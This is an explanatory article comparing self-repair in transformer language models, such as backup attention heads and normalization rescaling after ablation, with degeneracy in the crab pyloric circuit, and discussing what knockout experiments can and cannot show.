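# Self-repair in transformers and degeneracy in biological circuits

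## The two phenomena and the systems in which they occur

Self-repair occurs in language models. When a researcher disables one part of a model while it processes text, parts later in the computation change their output, which partly compensates for the loss. Degeneracy, a property of living systems, means that different structures or settings can do the same job. A classic case in neuroscience is the pyloric circuit, a small group of neurons that drives part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters.

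Biologists have long worked out what a part does by removing it and watching what fails, and people who study neural networks now do the same. Self-repair and degeneracy belong together because both cast doubt on the conclusion that a part does little when its removal causes little to fail. They do so for different reasons, and understanding the difference requires a basic knowledge of both systems.

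### How a transformer computes

The transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, as input. At each position in the sequence, it scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. Studies of self-repair mostly use the description of this process in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

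First an embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of some hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the start of the residual stream at that position. Every layer takes the stream as input, computes something from it and adds the result back in. No layer overwrites what was there, so at any depth the stream is simply the sum of the original embedding and everything that the layers so far have added. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the step for layer *l* as

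z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where *z* is the stream, *a* the output of an attention layer and *m* the output of an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer.

An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, averages their vectors using those weights, and adds a transformed version of the result to the stream. The heads in a layer work independently and their outputs add up, so a researcher can remove one head's contribution by subtracting it. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It passes the vector through a set of artificial neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, and adds the result to the stream.

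After the last layer, a normalization step divides the stream by a measure of its overall size. A final matrix, the unembedding, then converts the vector into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Because the unembedding is linear and the stream is a sum, each token's logit is also a sum if the normalizing factor is held fixed, with one term for each component of the model. That term is the component's direct effect.

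### Ablation, direct effect and total effect

Ablating a component means replacing its output partway through a run and letting the rest of the computation continue, with the model's weights unchanged. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the usual replacements. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses the component's output on a different input drawn from the same set.

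The results can depend heavily on which ablation method a researcher picks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value, since there is no reason to expect it to be a component's neutral state. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. A head that adds nearly the same vector on every input could therefore look vital under zero ablation and unimportant under mean ablation. Resample ablation has the advantage of inserting a value that the component actually produces, but the results vary a good deal with the input that value comes from. McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 alternative prompts to reduce this variation.

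Li and Janson attribute much of the disagreement to confusing two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information that later components needed. In what they call spoofing, the replacement value carries information of its own, and later components process the text as if it were a different text or end up in a state that no training text ever produced. To isolate deletion, they replace a component's output with the constant that does the least harm on the task. They tested this on GPT-2-small, a 2019 language model that is small by current standards, using indirect object identification, in which the model must complete a sentence about one person giving something to another with the recipient's name. For the median component, the least harmful constant did 11.1% of the damage of zero ablation, 17.7% of the damage of resample ablation and 33.0% of the damage of mean ablation. This constant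 is chosen to minimize damage, so its figure is a floor by construction. Even so, most of the damage that the common methods measured on this task was spoofing, which means that a knockout can make a component look more important than it is, as well as less.

The second choice is whether to let the other components respond to the ablation. If the researcher ablates a component and lets all later components respond, the change in output is the total effect. If the researcher instead resets every other component to its value in the intact run, the change is the direct effect. The table gives a made-up case in which the logit of the correct next token is 2.0 and head A supplies 0.5 of it.

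| Contribution to the correct token's logit | Intact model | A ablated, the rest held fixed | A ablated, the rest free to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Head B, in a later layer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| All other components | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Logit | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Ablating head A removes its direct contribution of 0.5 to the logit, but the logit falls by only 0.2 because head B contributes 0.3 more than before. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses the same two figures in its own illustration. It defines self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect, which here is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

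McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect for most layers and prompts in the 7-billion-parameter model they studied. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large throughout the model, because removing a component takes away its own contribution and should also disrupt the later components that depend on it. Early layers do behave somewhat like this, with large total effects and almost no direct ones.

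### The pyloric circuit

The stomatogastric ganglion, on the stomach of a crab or lobster, is a cluster of 26 to 30 neurons, depending on the species. According to *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits* (2017), it moves one region of the stomach with the pyloric rhythm, which repeats about once a second, and another with a slower rhythm, which repeats every 5 to 15 seconds.

The core of the pyloric circuit is made up of four types of neuron. The crab *Cancer borealis* has one anterior burster (AB), two pyloric dilators (PD), one lateral pyloric neuron (LP) and five pyloric neurons (PY). Electrical synapses, through which current flows directly from cell to cell, join AB to the two PDs so strongly that the three always fire together. These three neurons are the circuit's pacemaker, and AB produces bursts of spikes without needing rhythmic input.

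All the chemical synapses in the circuit are inhibitory. *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality* (Kispersky, Gutierrez and Marder, 2011) describes how LP and PY fire after the pacemaker inhibits them. A pacemaker burst silences LP and PY, and when it ends, both rebound. How soon each one fires depends on the strength of the inhibition it received and on its own membrane currents. LP fires first, then PY, and then the pacemaker bursts again, so the repeating order is PD, LP, PY.

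AB releases glutamate, which inhibits quickly, and the PD neurons release acetylcholine, which inhibits slowly. LP and PY inhibit each other. LP also inhibits the PD neurons, and *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator* (2013) identifies this as the only feedback the pacemaker receives from the rest of the circuit. PY has no synapse onto the PD neurons.

That missing synapse illustrates why neuroscientists remove cells instead of only recording from them. Kispersky and colleagues applied Granger causality, a statistical test of whether the past of one signal helps to predict another, to recordings from four crabs. The test indicated that PY influenced PD in all four. PY fires just before PD in every cycle, and the rhythm is so regular that the test could not distinguish firing earlier from causing the later firing. The researchers who originally mapped the wiring,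 in lobsters, had both recorded from inside the neurons and deleted individual cells.

A wiring diagram does not determine most of the circuit's behaviour, because it omits the conductances, which are the strengths of the channels and synapses. A conductance measures how readily a type of ion channel, or a synapse, passes current. The current equals the conductance times the difference between the membrane's voltage and the voltage at which that current reverses direction. A neuron has many types of channel, each with its own conductance. In the model behind *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025), every neuron has nine currents: one of sodium, two of calcium, three of potassium, a leak, an inward current that switches on when the voltage drops, and one that neuromodulators control. Seven chemical synapses connect the model cells.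 Even with AB and PD merged into a single cell, a modeller has to set dozens of conductances.

Knockouts differ slightly between the two systems. A transformer computes in one direction, so only components after the ablated one can compensate for it. The pyloric circuit is a loop, so a change in LP feeds back to LP through the pacemaker. McGrath and colleagues observe that someone who intervenes on a neural network knows every parameter, can see every value at once and can repeat the run at will, which is almost the opposite of the usual position in causal research. This access makes it possible to freeze the rest of the network and measure a direct effect. An experimenter who deletes LP from a living ganglion usually cannot do this, and sees the total effect.

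### Redundancy, degeneracy and compensation

The standard definition of degeneracy in biology comes from a 2001 article by Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally. As given in *Variability of Neuronal Responses* (Chervyakov, Sinitsyn and Piradov, 2016), elements are degenerate under this definition when they differ in structure but can do the same job or produce the same output. Redundancy means that identical elements perform the same function. A spare tyre of the same make is redundant with the car's other tyres, whereas a train is degenerate with the car for someone who only needs to get home.

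The genetic code is the simplest biological example of degeneracy. Cells build proteins from 20 amino acids, which are specified by codons, or triplets of RNA letters. The four RNA letters can form 64 codons, far more than the number of amino acids. UCU, UCC, UCA and UCG all stand for serine, so a mutation in the last letter of any of them doesn't change the protein. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* (2025) uses this example and describes the surplus of codons as redundancy, in the looser everyday sense of the word. In Edelman and Gally's terms, the four codons are degenerate because they are different molecules with the same effect.

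*Degeneracy in epilepsy* (2023) notes that degenerate elements, unlike identical ones, may behave differently when the context changes. The serine codons UCU and UCA are an example. Changing the middle letter to A turns UCU into UAU, which codes for tyrosine, but turns UCA into UAA, which signals the cell to stop building the protein. An experiment under a single condition therefore cannot establish whether two parts that behave alike are identical.

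Chervyakov and colleagues divide the degeneracy of neural networks into three kinds. It is parametric when different combinations of conductances give similar activity, dynamical when different patterns of activity lead to the same behaviour, and structural when different groups of neurons carry out the same function. A well-known example of parametric degeneracy is a 2004 simulation study by Prinz, Bucher and Marder, in which pyloric circuits with the same wiring but very different conductances produced nearly the same rhythm.

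The circuit might also contain plain redundancy, since it has two PDs and five PYs, but cells of the same type may not be identical. Bernard (2023), in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, thinks it plausible that neighbouring cortical cells of one type, which look alike under the microscope, contain different sets of ion channels and still do the same work. If that holds generally, strict redundancy may be rare in nervous systems.

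Compensation is any change elsewhere in a system that offsets a loss, whatever its speed or cause. It is an event, whereas degeneracy is a relation between structures that can hold even when the system is inactive. Self-repair is a very fast form of compensation that occurs within a single forward pass, without any change to the model's weights. A neuron that slowly adjusts its ion channels after an injury also compensates, but through a process that shares only its outcome with self-repair.

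### One system after a loss, many systems with one output

How a single system responds when it loses a part and how many different systems can produce the same output are separate questions, though they are easily confused. A hundred crabs might produce the same rhythm with a hundred different sets of conductances, and every one of those circuits might still fail permanently when an experimenter blocks a single channel type. Alternatively, all hundred circuits might have identical conductances, and each might recover within an hour of the block.

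Bernard's essay shows how easily the two can be conflated. He presents two model pyloric circuits from the 2004 study that have different conductances but matching rhythms. He then imagines that the LP neuron in the first circuit can no longer make a certain calcium-activated potassium channel, and suggests that the circuit could keep its rhythm by shifting to the settings of the second. That may be possible, but the second circuit shows only that suitable settings exist. To reach them, the first circuit would need some process that alters its other conductances in the right direction and before the animal suffers from the loss. Comparing two finished circuits provides no evidence of such a process.

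The best-known findings on self-repair and degeneracy answer different questions, so it would be a mistake to treat them as the same phenomenon. Self-repair concerns how one system behaves after it loses a component. Every copy of GPT-2-small has the same weights, so an ablation study of that model examines a single individual, however many prompts it uses. The 2004 pyloric result concerns many systems that produce the same output with nothing removed. A fair comparison would also need evidence on what living circuits do after they lose a cell or a current, and on whether separately trained networks produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms.

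Both questions bear on the inference from knockouts that a part is unimportant if removing it changes little. Indirect object identification in GPT-2-small shows how this inference can fail. Three attention heads, called name movers, are largely responsible for writing the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correct name normally leads its rival by 2.57 logits, and that ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28. Eight other heads, called backup heads, make up most of the difference. Judged by that small change alone, the name movers would seem unimportant. The backup heads might well seem unimportant too, since ablating any one of them in the intact model has little effect. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can match an irrelevant component on every measure they compare: its activation,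 the output's sensitivity to it, and the effect of ablating it alone.

Across many systems, the inference fails in another way, even without compensation. Bernard imagines a drug that blocks the same calcium-dependent potassium current in a number of animals. The drug has a large effect in animals whose rhythm relies on the current, but it may have none in animals with other settings. The average effect is then moderate and might not describe any of the animals. It would be a mistake to infer from a weak result in one crab what the current does in the species.

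Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component whose loss the rest of the network makes up for is irrelevant, or important and compensated for. The question is hard partly because "important" can refer to what the component contributes while the system is intact or to what the system would lose without it. A knockout measures the second. Measuring the direct effect too is a clear improvement, but a toy model by McGrath and colleagues can be used to show that even the two measurements together may not settle the question. An early component passes on a signal *u*, and a later one adds a response to it. In one version, the later component always subtracts whatever the early one adds, so the output is zero. In the other, it adds nothing until the early component fails, and then supplies *u* itself, so the output is *u*. Ablating the early component with the later one frozen lowers the output by *u*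 in both versions. If the later one is free to respond, the output does not change in either. Both measurements are therefore the same in the two versions, although in the first the early component's signal never reached the output.

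## How much language models recover when one part is removed

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found self-repair unexpectedly while studying how GPT-2-small performs indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, they ablated the heads they knew wrote the answer, to check whether they had overlooked any others, and the model still answered almost as well as before. Two further studies, from 2023 and 2024, measured the effect in whole layers and then in single heads on ordinary text. These three papers still supply most of the basic numbers on self-repair. Studies from 2026 measured the IOI case more closely and tested for similar recovery in models that process tables and in intact language models given damaged input.

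### Name movers and backup heads

A typical IOI sentence begins "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured how far the correct name's logit exceeded the other name's. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2-small had an average margin of 3.56 and ranked the correct name above the other one 99.3% of the time.

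A model can solve the task by finding all the names so far, dropping any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. The researchers found heads for each step. Some detect that John has appeared before. Others use this signal to steer the attention of later heads, called name movers, away from John. The name movers then attend to Mary and copy her name to the output. The 2022 preprint of *Interpretability in the Wild* lists 26 of the model's 144 heads in the circuit, and the conference version lists 28.

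To find the name movers, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a matching sentence about three unrelated people, and let the change reach the logits without passing through any other head. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number, then head number, both counted from zero) caused the largest falls in the margin. On average, these three put 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. The researchers also simulated what each head would write if it attended only to one of the names. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with under 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the name they attend to.

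Wang and colleagues then mean-ablated all three name movers together, using averages over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. This removed information about which name was due but kept the information that a name was due. The margin fell by only 5%, or a little under 0.2. When they repeated their search in the ablated model, they found a different set of heads driving the answer. They used the term "backup name movers" for the eight heads that changed the margin by more than 2% and belonged to no other class.

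Four of the eight heads behave much like the original name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one prefers the wrong name, and one follows the second mention of the wrong name. Wang and colleagues describe their selection as arbitrary and report that the exact choice of heads made little difference to the circuit's behavior.

The ablation could not have changed the output of two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7. They are in layer 9, alongside two of the ablated heads and before the third, and all heads in a layer read the same residual stream. Any increase in their influence on the answer must have come from how later layers and the final normalization processed that output. Some of the recovery also came from outside the eight backup heads. The two heads that normally lower the correct name's score lowered it less after the ablation, and one of them, 10.7, began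 to raise it.

The word "backup" also suggests a head that acts only when another fails, but that describes these heads only on this task. Rushing and Nanda point out that on a wider range of text, the same heads sometimes move names while every other head is working normally.

Gong and colleagues measured how backup heads take over from the name movers. The margin fell by 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%. This percentage is not directly comparable with the earlier 5%, because they used zero ablation and a single sentence template, with 96 prompts in each of four samples. The combined direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, increasing step by step as the researchers removed more name movers, while the contribution of randomly chosen heads stayed flat.

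A larger contribution does not prove that the backups kept the answer correct, since other components might have changed too. Gong and colleagues therefore ablated the name movers again and froze the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell by about 0.85 with the backups frozen and 0.28 with them free to respond, so their response recovered 0.57, or about two thirds of the loss. This is less than the 1.11 by which their direct contribution had risen, probably because other components offset part of the increase.

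Two comparisons suggest that the original list of eight heads is only a rough guide to which heads do the repairing. Freezing eight random heads caused an average drop of 0.27, but the results varied so much between draws that some random sets evidently mattered. Freezing the eight heads that Gong and colleagues' own method ranked highest, only four of which are on the original list, caused a drop of 0.90.

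Nothing about the intact model would have led anyone to look for these heads. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler circuit without the backups and the two opposing heads. When they ablated everything outside each circuit, the simpler circuit's margin was within about 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the complete circuit. A researcher who checked only whether a circuit reproduces the model's normal performance could have stopped at the simpler one.

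### Whole layers on factual prompts

IOI is a single narrow task, and GPT-2-small was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had made the model robust to damage. McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of recovery in a much larger model trained without dropout. They were trying to automate ablation studies when they noticed that the network kept changing in response to their interventions. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one, but they admit that the myth does not quite fit because the model recovers less than it loses.

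Their Chinchilla-family model had 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. For each prompt, they tracked the logit of the token to which the intact model gave the highest probability. They subtracted the average logit over the whole vocabulary so that a shift affecting all tokens equally would not count.

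The method has three steps. First, the researchers recorded the direct effect of every attention and MLP layer in the intact model. Then they resample-ablated one layer and recorded all the direct effects again. Finally, they added up the changes in the layers after the ablated one. For an ablation of attention layer *k*, this sum is the compensatory effect:

CE(k) = Σ ΔDE(a(l)) for l > k + Σ ΔDE(m(l)) for l ≥ k

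Here *a*(*l*) and *m*(*l*) are the outputs of the attention and MLP parts of layer *l*, and ΔDE is a part's direct effect after the ablation minus its direct effect before. The second sum starts at *k* because each layer's MLP comes after its attention.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ablated layer contributed 1.0 to the logit. After the ablation, a later attention layer's contribution rises from 0.3 to 0.7, and a later MLP layer that had lowered the logit by 0.5 lowers it by only 0.2. The compensatory effect is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0.

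In one example from McGrath and colleagues, ablating attention layer 18 considerably raised the direct effect of attention layer 20, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Across all the prompts, the relation between a layer's contribution and how much later layers compensated for its removal was strongest in the middle-to-late layers. It peaked at layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. When a middle layer was ablated, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

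The 92% describes how predictable the response was from one prompt to the next, while the 70% describes its size. A response that always restored exactly a tenth of the loss would score 100% for predictability. The fitted line had a slope below one for every layer past the thirteenth, so the recovery was incomplete and each ablation still lowered the logit. There was less recovery to measure in the early layers, which have almost no direct effect to restore, and in the last layers, which have too few layers after them to restore much.

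The source of the recovery also changed with depth. After ablations in the earlier layers, other attention layers did much of the compensating, as the name "Hydra effect" suggests. By layer 23, where the best-known figure for the effect was measured, almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers that had been lowering the logit and now lowered it less.

Ablating a whole layer is imprecise because it removes every head in the layer, whether or not that head was helping with the prompt. The study also covered only one model and one kind of text, and McGrath and colleagues asked whether the effect extended to the rest of the model's training data.

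### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda took up that question in 2024. They resample-ablated one attention head at a time on text from The Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models. Their main experiment ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens, and they repeated it on other Pythia models, two sizes of GPT-2 and Llama-7B. They measured the logit of the token that came next in the text, whereas McGrath and colleagues had measured the logit of the model's top prediction.

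For each head and token, Rushing and Nanda computed self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. This difference is negative when removing a helpful head lowers the logit by more than the head directly contributed, because later components depended on its output. Rushing and Nanda regard this as breakage and left it out of their study.

They plotted each head's average direct effect against the average change in the logit when they ablated it. A head without self-repair would lie on a diagonal line, since the logit would lose exactly what the head had supplied. A head with full self-repair would lie on the horizontal axis. In Pythia-1B, many heads fell in between, including some in the last layer. No attention or MLP layers come after those heads, so only the final normalization could have compensated for their loss.

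A typical head has a large direct effect on only a small share of tokens, so averages over all tokens can hide most of what it does. Rushing and Nanda therefore also measured self-repair on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers of all the models showed self-repair on these tokens too, but the amount varied widely between heads, and no simple rule, such as a fixed 70% recovery for all late heads, fitted the data.

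The variation was just as large within a single head. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of these heads showed clear self-repair on average, but the result for any one token could be far from the average. The model sometimes restored almost none of the head's contribution and sometimes restored more than the head had contributed, so that the correct token scored higher without the head. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it raises the logit by 0.1, self-repair is 0.6. For the other two heads, the direct effect on a token did not predict how much the logit would change when the head was removed. One of them, head 14 in layer 20, still had large direct effects, and Rushing and Nanda suggest that later components may make up for its removal almost completely.

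The researchers who removed single heads had expected cleaner results than removing whole layers gives, and were surprised not to get them. A layer's output is the sum of many heads, so some of the variation between heads may cancel out when researchers remove them all together. This could help explain why the relation at layer 23 of the Chinchilla model looked so orderly. The prompts may also matter, since factual statements resemble each other more than a million tokens of mixed text do.

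The noise also makes it hard to state what percentage of a typical head's direct effect is repaired. If a head adds 0.01 to a token's logit and the logit happens to rise by 0.09 when the head is removed, self-repair is 0.10, or 1,000% of the direct effect. A few such tokens can dominate an average. Rushing and Nanda therefore kept only the tokens with the largest direct effects and limited each percentage to between 0 and 100, but they warn that both choices change the result considerably. Their study shows that self-repair is common among late heads, but it does not give a percentage for individual heads comparable to the 70% figure for layers.

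It also covers only one way in which heads contribute. Some heads supply information to other heads but have almost no direct effect on the prediction of the next token, so there is almost no direct effect to restore when they are removed. Two well-known kinds of head that help a model continue repeated sequences did not seem to be self-repaired, though Rushing and Nanda present this as an informal observation.

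### Whether ablation can still find the important heads

Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair usually does not prevent ablation from finding important heads. To identify a circuit, a researcher only has to decide which heads belong to it, not measure the exact effect of each. A few heads matter a great deal for a given behaviour while most hardly matter, so even a heavily reduced effect can stand out. If a head contributes 2.0 logits and the model recovers 70% of that when the head is ablated, the measured effect is still 0.6 logits, far more than that of a head that contributed only 0.05 to begin with. McGrath and colleagues make a similar point about automated ablation, which still provides some signal as long as compensation stays below 100%.

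The argument depends on recovery being partial and fairly even, and Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that it can be neither. If some heads' losses are repaired more than others', the heads' ranking can change. A head that contributes 0.4 but whose loss is 80% repaired has a measured effect of 0.08 when removed, which ranks it below a head that contributes 0.1 with no repair. Most such errors would affect heads near the borderline.

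A more serious problem arises when the model fully compensates for the removed part, or overcompensates. Rushing and Nanda expect this on some narrow sets of prompts. Circuit researchers mostly use narrow sets because they need many sentences that require the same computation. Recovery is close to complete on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, where Wang and colleagues found the name mover heads through their direct effects.

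Even when the argument holds, it applies only to heads that are active in the intact model. Allowing for partial recovery does not make a dormant backup head look more important. Gong and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2-small by the effect of ablating each one alone, then checked where the eight documented backups fell. With zero ablation, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With mean ablation, the figure was 75%. Single ablations therefore provide some information about which heads are backups, but the amount depends on the replacement value and is not enough to identify them reliably.

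### Skipped layers

Skipping a layer passes the residual stream to the next layer unchanged, which is equivalent to zero-ablating everything the layer would have added. Language models tolerate this well in the middle of the network. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) cites work by Lad and colleagues in which models kept 72–95% of their predictions after middle layers were deleted or swapped. The early and final layers were much more sensitive. Keeping a prediction is a lenient standard, however, because the top token can lose much of its lead and still rank first.

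Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, ran similar experiments on six tabular foundation models. These transformers take a table in which only some rows have labels and predict the missing labels in a single pass. Most were trained on artificial tables. The researchers skipped one layer at a time and tested the models on 49 classification tasks. In most models, skipping an early layer did the most damage, while skipping a middle or late layer did little or none.

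A model that still performs well after a layer is skipped may not have needed that layer, or it may have suffered a loss and then recovered. To distinguish between these explanations, Balef and colleagues trained a separate decoder for every layer to turn that layer's internal state into a prediction, then measured performance from the skipped layer onwards. Performance should stay level if the skipped layer was superfluous, but drop and then recover if the model repairs itself.

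In tests of six models that process tables, performance dropped and then recovered in the middle and later layers, most clearly in TabPFN(v2). It generally did not recover when the first layer was skipped. Two of the models, TabICL and LimiX-2M, were less affected than the others by the loss of an early layer. Both process the table extensively before it reaches the layers tested, so those layers probably do less essential work.

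The drop-and-recovery pattern is better evidence than final performance alone, but it has weaknesses. Each decoder was trained on the states of an intact model, so after a skip it may decode the next state poorly even if that state contains all the necessary information. This would exaggerate both the drop and the recovery. The experiment also does not measure direct effects, so it cannot show that any later layer changed its contribution because an earlier one was missing. If every layer improves the prediction a little in much the same way, performance will recover after a skip without any layer taking on a new role.

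Another experiment in the same paper makes this second explanation plausible. Balef and colleagues trained a small tabular model with six layers and another with one layer that it applied up to six times. The two performed almost equally well, while a model that used its single layer only once did clearly worse. Repeating one step is evidently enough for much of what such a model does. A network that works this way could lose one step and recover most of its performance through the remaining steps. However, the models were small and performed worse than the best tabular models.

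The tabular results do not apply directly to language models. According to Balef and colleagues, swapping two layers affects tabular models more than language models. Removing the last layer usually harms a language model noticeably, while tabular models depend less on theirs. Early layers are crucial in both.

### Damaged inputs

Language models also recover when every component works normally but part of the text is wrong or missing. Garg and Beck studied this in two small transformers, with 4 and 10 layers, that had attention heads but no MLPs. The models learned to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8 by training only on correct sequences. The researchers then corrupted 10% to 90% of the numbers in each test sequence without changing the right answer. With 40% corrupted, the larger model still answered correctly half the time. Five pretrained language models, with 1 to 32 billion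 parameters, also answered many questions correctly after the researchers deleted, replaced or misspelled words or inserted irrelevant sentences.

To trace the recovery, Garg and Beck ran a model on a corrupted input and replaced its internal state at chosen positions with the state from the clean run. At the first layer of the 10-layer model, the replacement changed the answer's logit about 20 times as much at corrupted positions as at uncorrupted ones. By the fourth or fifth layer, the effect was larger at uncorrupted positions, and in the late layers nearly all of the effect was at the position where the model makes its prediction. The pretrained models showed the same general shift, but its depth varied with the task.

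Garg and Beck call recovery from corrupted input related to self-repair but distinct from it. Ablation removes a part of the model without changing the input, so a researcher can compare what the part contributed with what the model lost. Corruption removes information from the input but leaves the model intact, so there is no missing direct effect for other components to restore. How well the model copes depends partly on how much of the lost information can be inferred from the rest of the input. In the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, any two correct neighbouring numbers are enough to work out the step, so a model that uses all the evidence can tolerate several wrong numbers. A pretrained model may also be able to answer a factual question from its training and hardly need the damaged passage.

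Successful and failed runs also differed in their internal states. In the 10-layer model, the states in successful runs stayed close to those in the corresponding clean runs at every layer, at least at the position where the model makes its prediction. The cosine similarity between the two states, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, was about 0.95 throughout. In failed runs it had dropped to about 0.40 by the last layer. In successful runs, the damage therefore seems to have barely changed the computation, rather than disrupting it and being repaired in later layers.

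In one experiment, Garg and Beck corrupted the input and also ablated four, six or all eight heads in one layer. Accuracy stayed close to what it had been with the heads in place. They conclude that the recovery does not depend on any particular group of heads within a layer. But they averaged this result over the layers they targeted, which could hide a single layer on which recovery depended heavily.

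## What produces the recovery in language models

Part of the recovery after an ablation does not depend on changes in later heads or MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head, held every later component at its value from the intact run, and let only the final normalization change. The logit recovered noticeably compared with a run in which they also froze the normalization. They had expected heads and MLP layers to do nearly all the repairing. Those components supply much of the remaining recovery, but a component's contribution can rise either because it has taken over the ablated head's work or because it has stopped cancelling that head's output.

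### Normalization

The final normalization divides the residual stream by a factor *S*, which is proportional to the length of the stream's vector. If *r* is the stream and *L* is the direction that raises the correct token's logit, the logit is *r* · *L* / *S*. Ablating a head changes the stream by Δ*H*, the head's new output minus its old one, and changes the factor from *S* to *S*′. If no other component responds, the new logit is

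(*r* + Δ*H*) · *L* / *S*′ = (*S*/*S*′) × (logit + ΔDE)

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original factor *S*. Subtracting the old logit gives

Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × ΔDE

The first term is the repair, and the second is the expected loss, slightly rescaled. If the ablation shortens the stream, *S*/*S*′ is greater than one and the normalization amplifies everything that remains. Even a ratio slightly above one can offset some or all of the loss, because it applies to the whole logit and not just to the head's share. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the ablated head supplied 0.5 of it, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so the normalization alone makes up 0.19 of the lost 0.5. With a ratio of 1.06, the logit would rise by 0.07.

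Whether ablating a head shortens the stream depends on how the head's output, *h*, aligns with the sum of all the other outputs, *q*. The squared length of the stream is |*q*|² + 2*q* · *h* + |*h*|². Zero ablation removes the last two terms, so the stream shrinks unless *h* points strongly against *q*. Resample ablation replaces *h* with another output of the same head, which may be about as long but probably has little to do with the current text. The stream then shrinks mainly because it loses the alignment term, 2*q* · *h*. Rushing and Nanda expect the alignment to be strongest where the head has a large direct effect, since other components are then probably promoting the same token.

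They checked this on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio *S*/*S*′ was above one for 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token and only the normalization comes after it.

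Across several models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization restores around 30% of a head's direct effect, a figure they present as a rough indication. Because they again capped each token's percentage at 100, an average of 30% could also mean that normalization restored more than the whole direct effect on 30% of the tokens and nothing on the others. In places they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a model restores half of a head's direct effect, 30% of the direct effect is 60% of the self-repair.

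Rescaling is also a limited form of repair because it multiplies all the logits by the same factor. It can widen the lead of a token that is still ahead, but it cannot restore a lead that the ablation has reversed. Rushing and Nanda regard it as a side effect of the arithmetic and suggest freezing the normalization during an ablation, or at least not replacing outputs with zeros.

### Erasure and anti-erasure

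Later components can also restore a logit by suppressing it less. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component P adds *x* to a logit, and a later component N responds to P by adding −0.7*x*, for a total of 0.3*x*. Zero-ablating P removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. Because P's direct effect was *x*, the other 0.7*x* counts as self-repair. N's cancelling of P is called erasure, and the loss of that cancelling is called anti-erasure.

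The recovery depends on the causal link from P to N. If N opposed P only because both responded to some earlier component, removing P would leave N's −0.7*x* in place, and the logit would fall by the full *x*.

McGrath and colleagues had seen this pattern in whole MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda traced it to individual neurons. They ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and, for each token, found the neuron in that layer whose contribution to the correct token's logit rose most. On many tokens, this neuron had been lowering the logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward. The layer as a whole was usually raising the logit, so measuring only its total effect would have missed this neuron's erasure.

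A few neurons can produce much of this repair. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most active repairing neuron in the last layer compensated for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved vary from text to text. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the last layer change slightly after an ablation, in directions that largely cancel.

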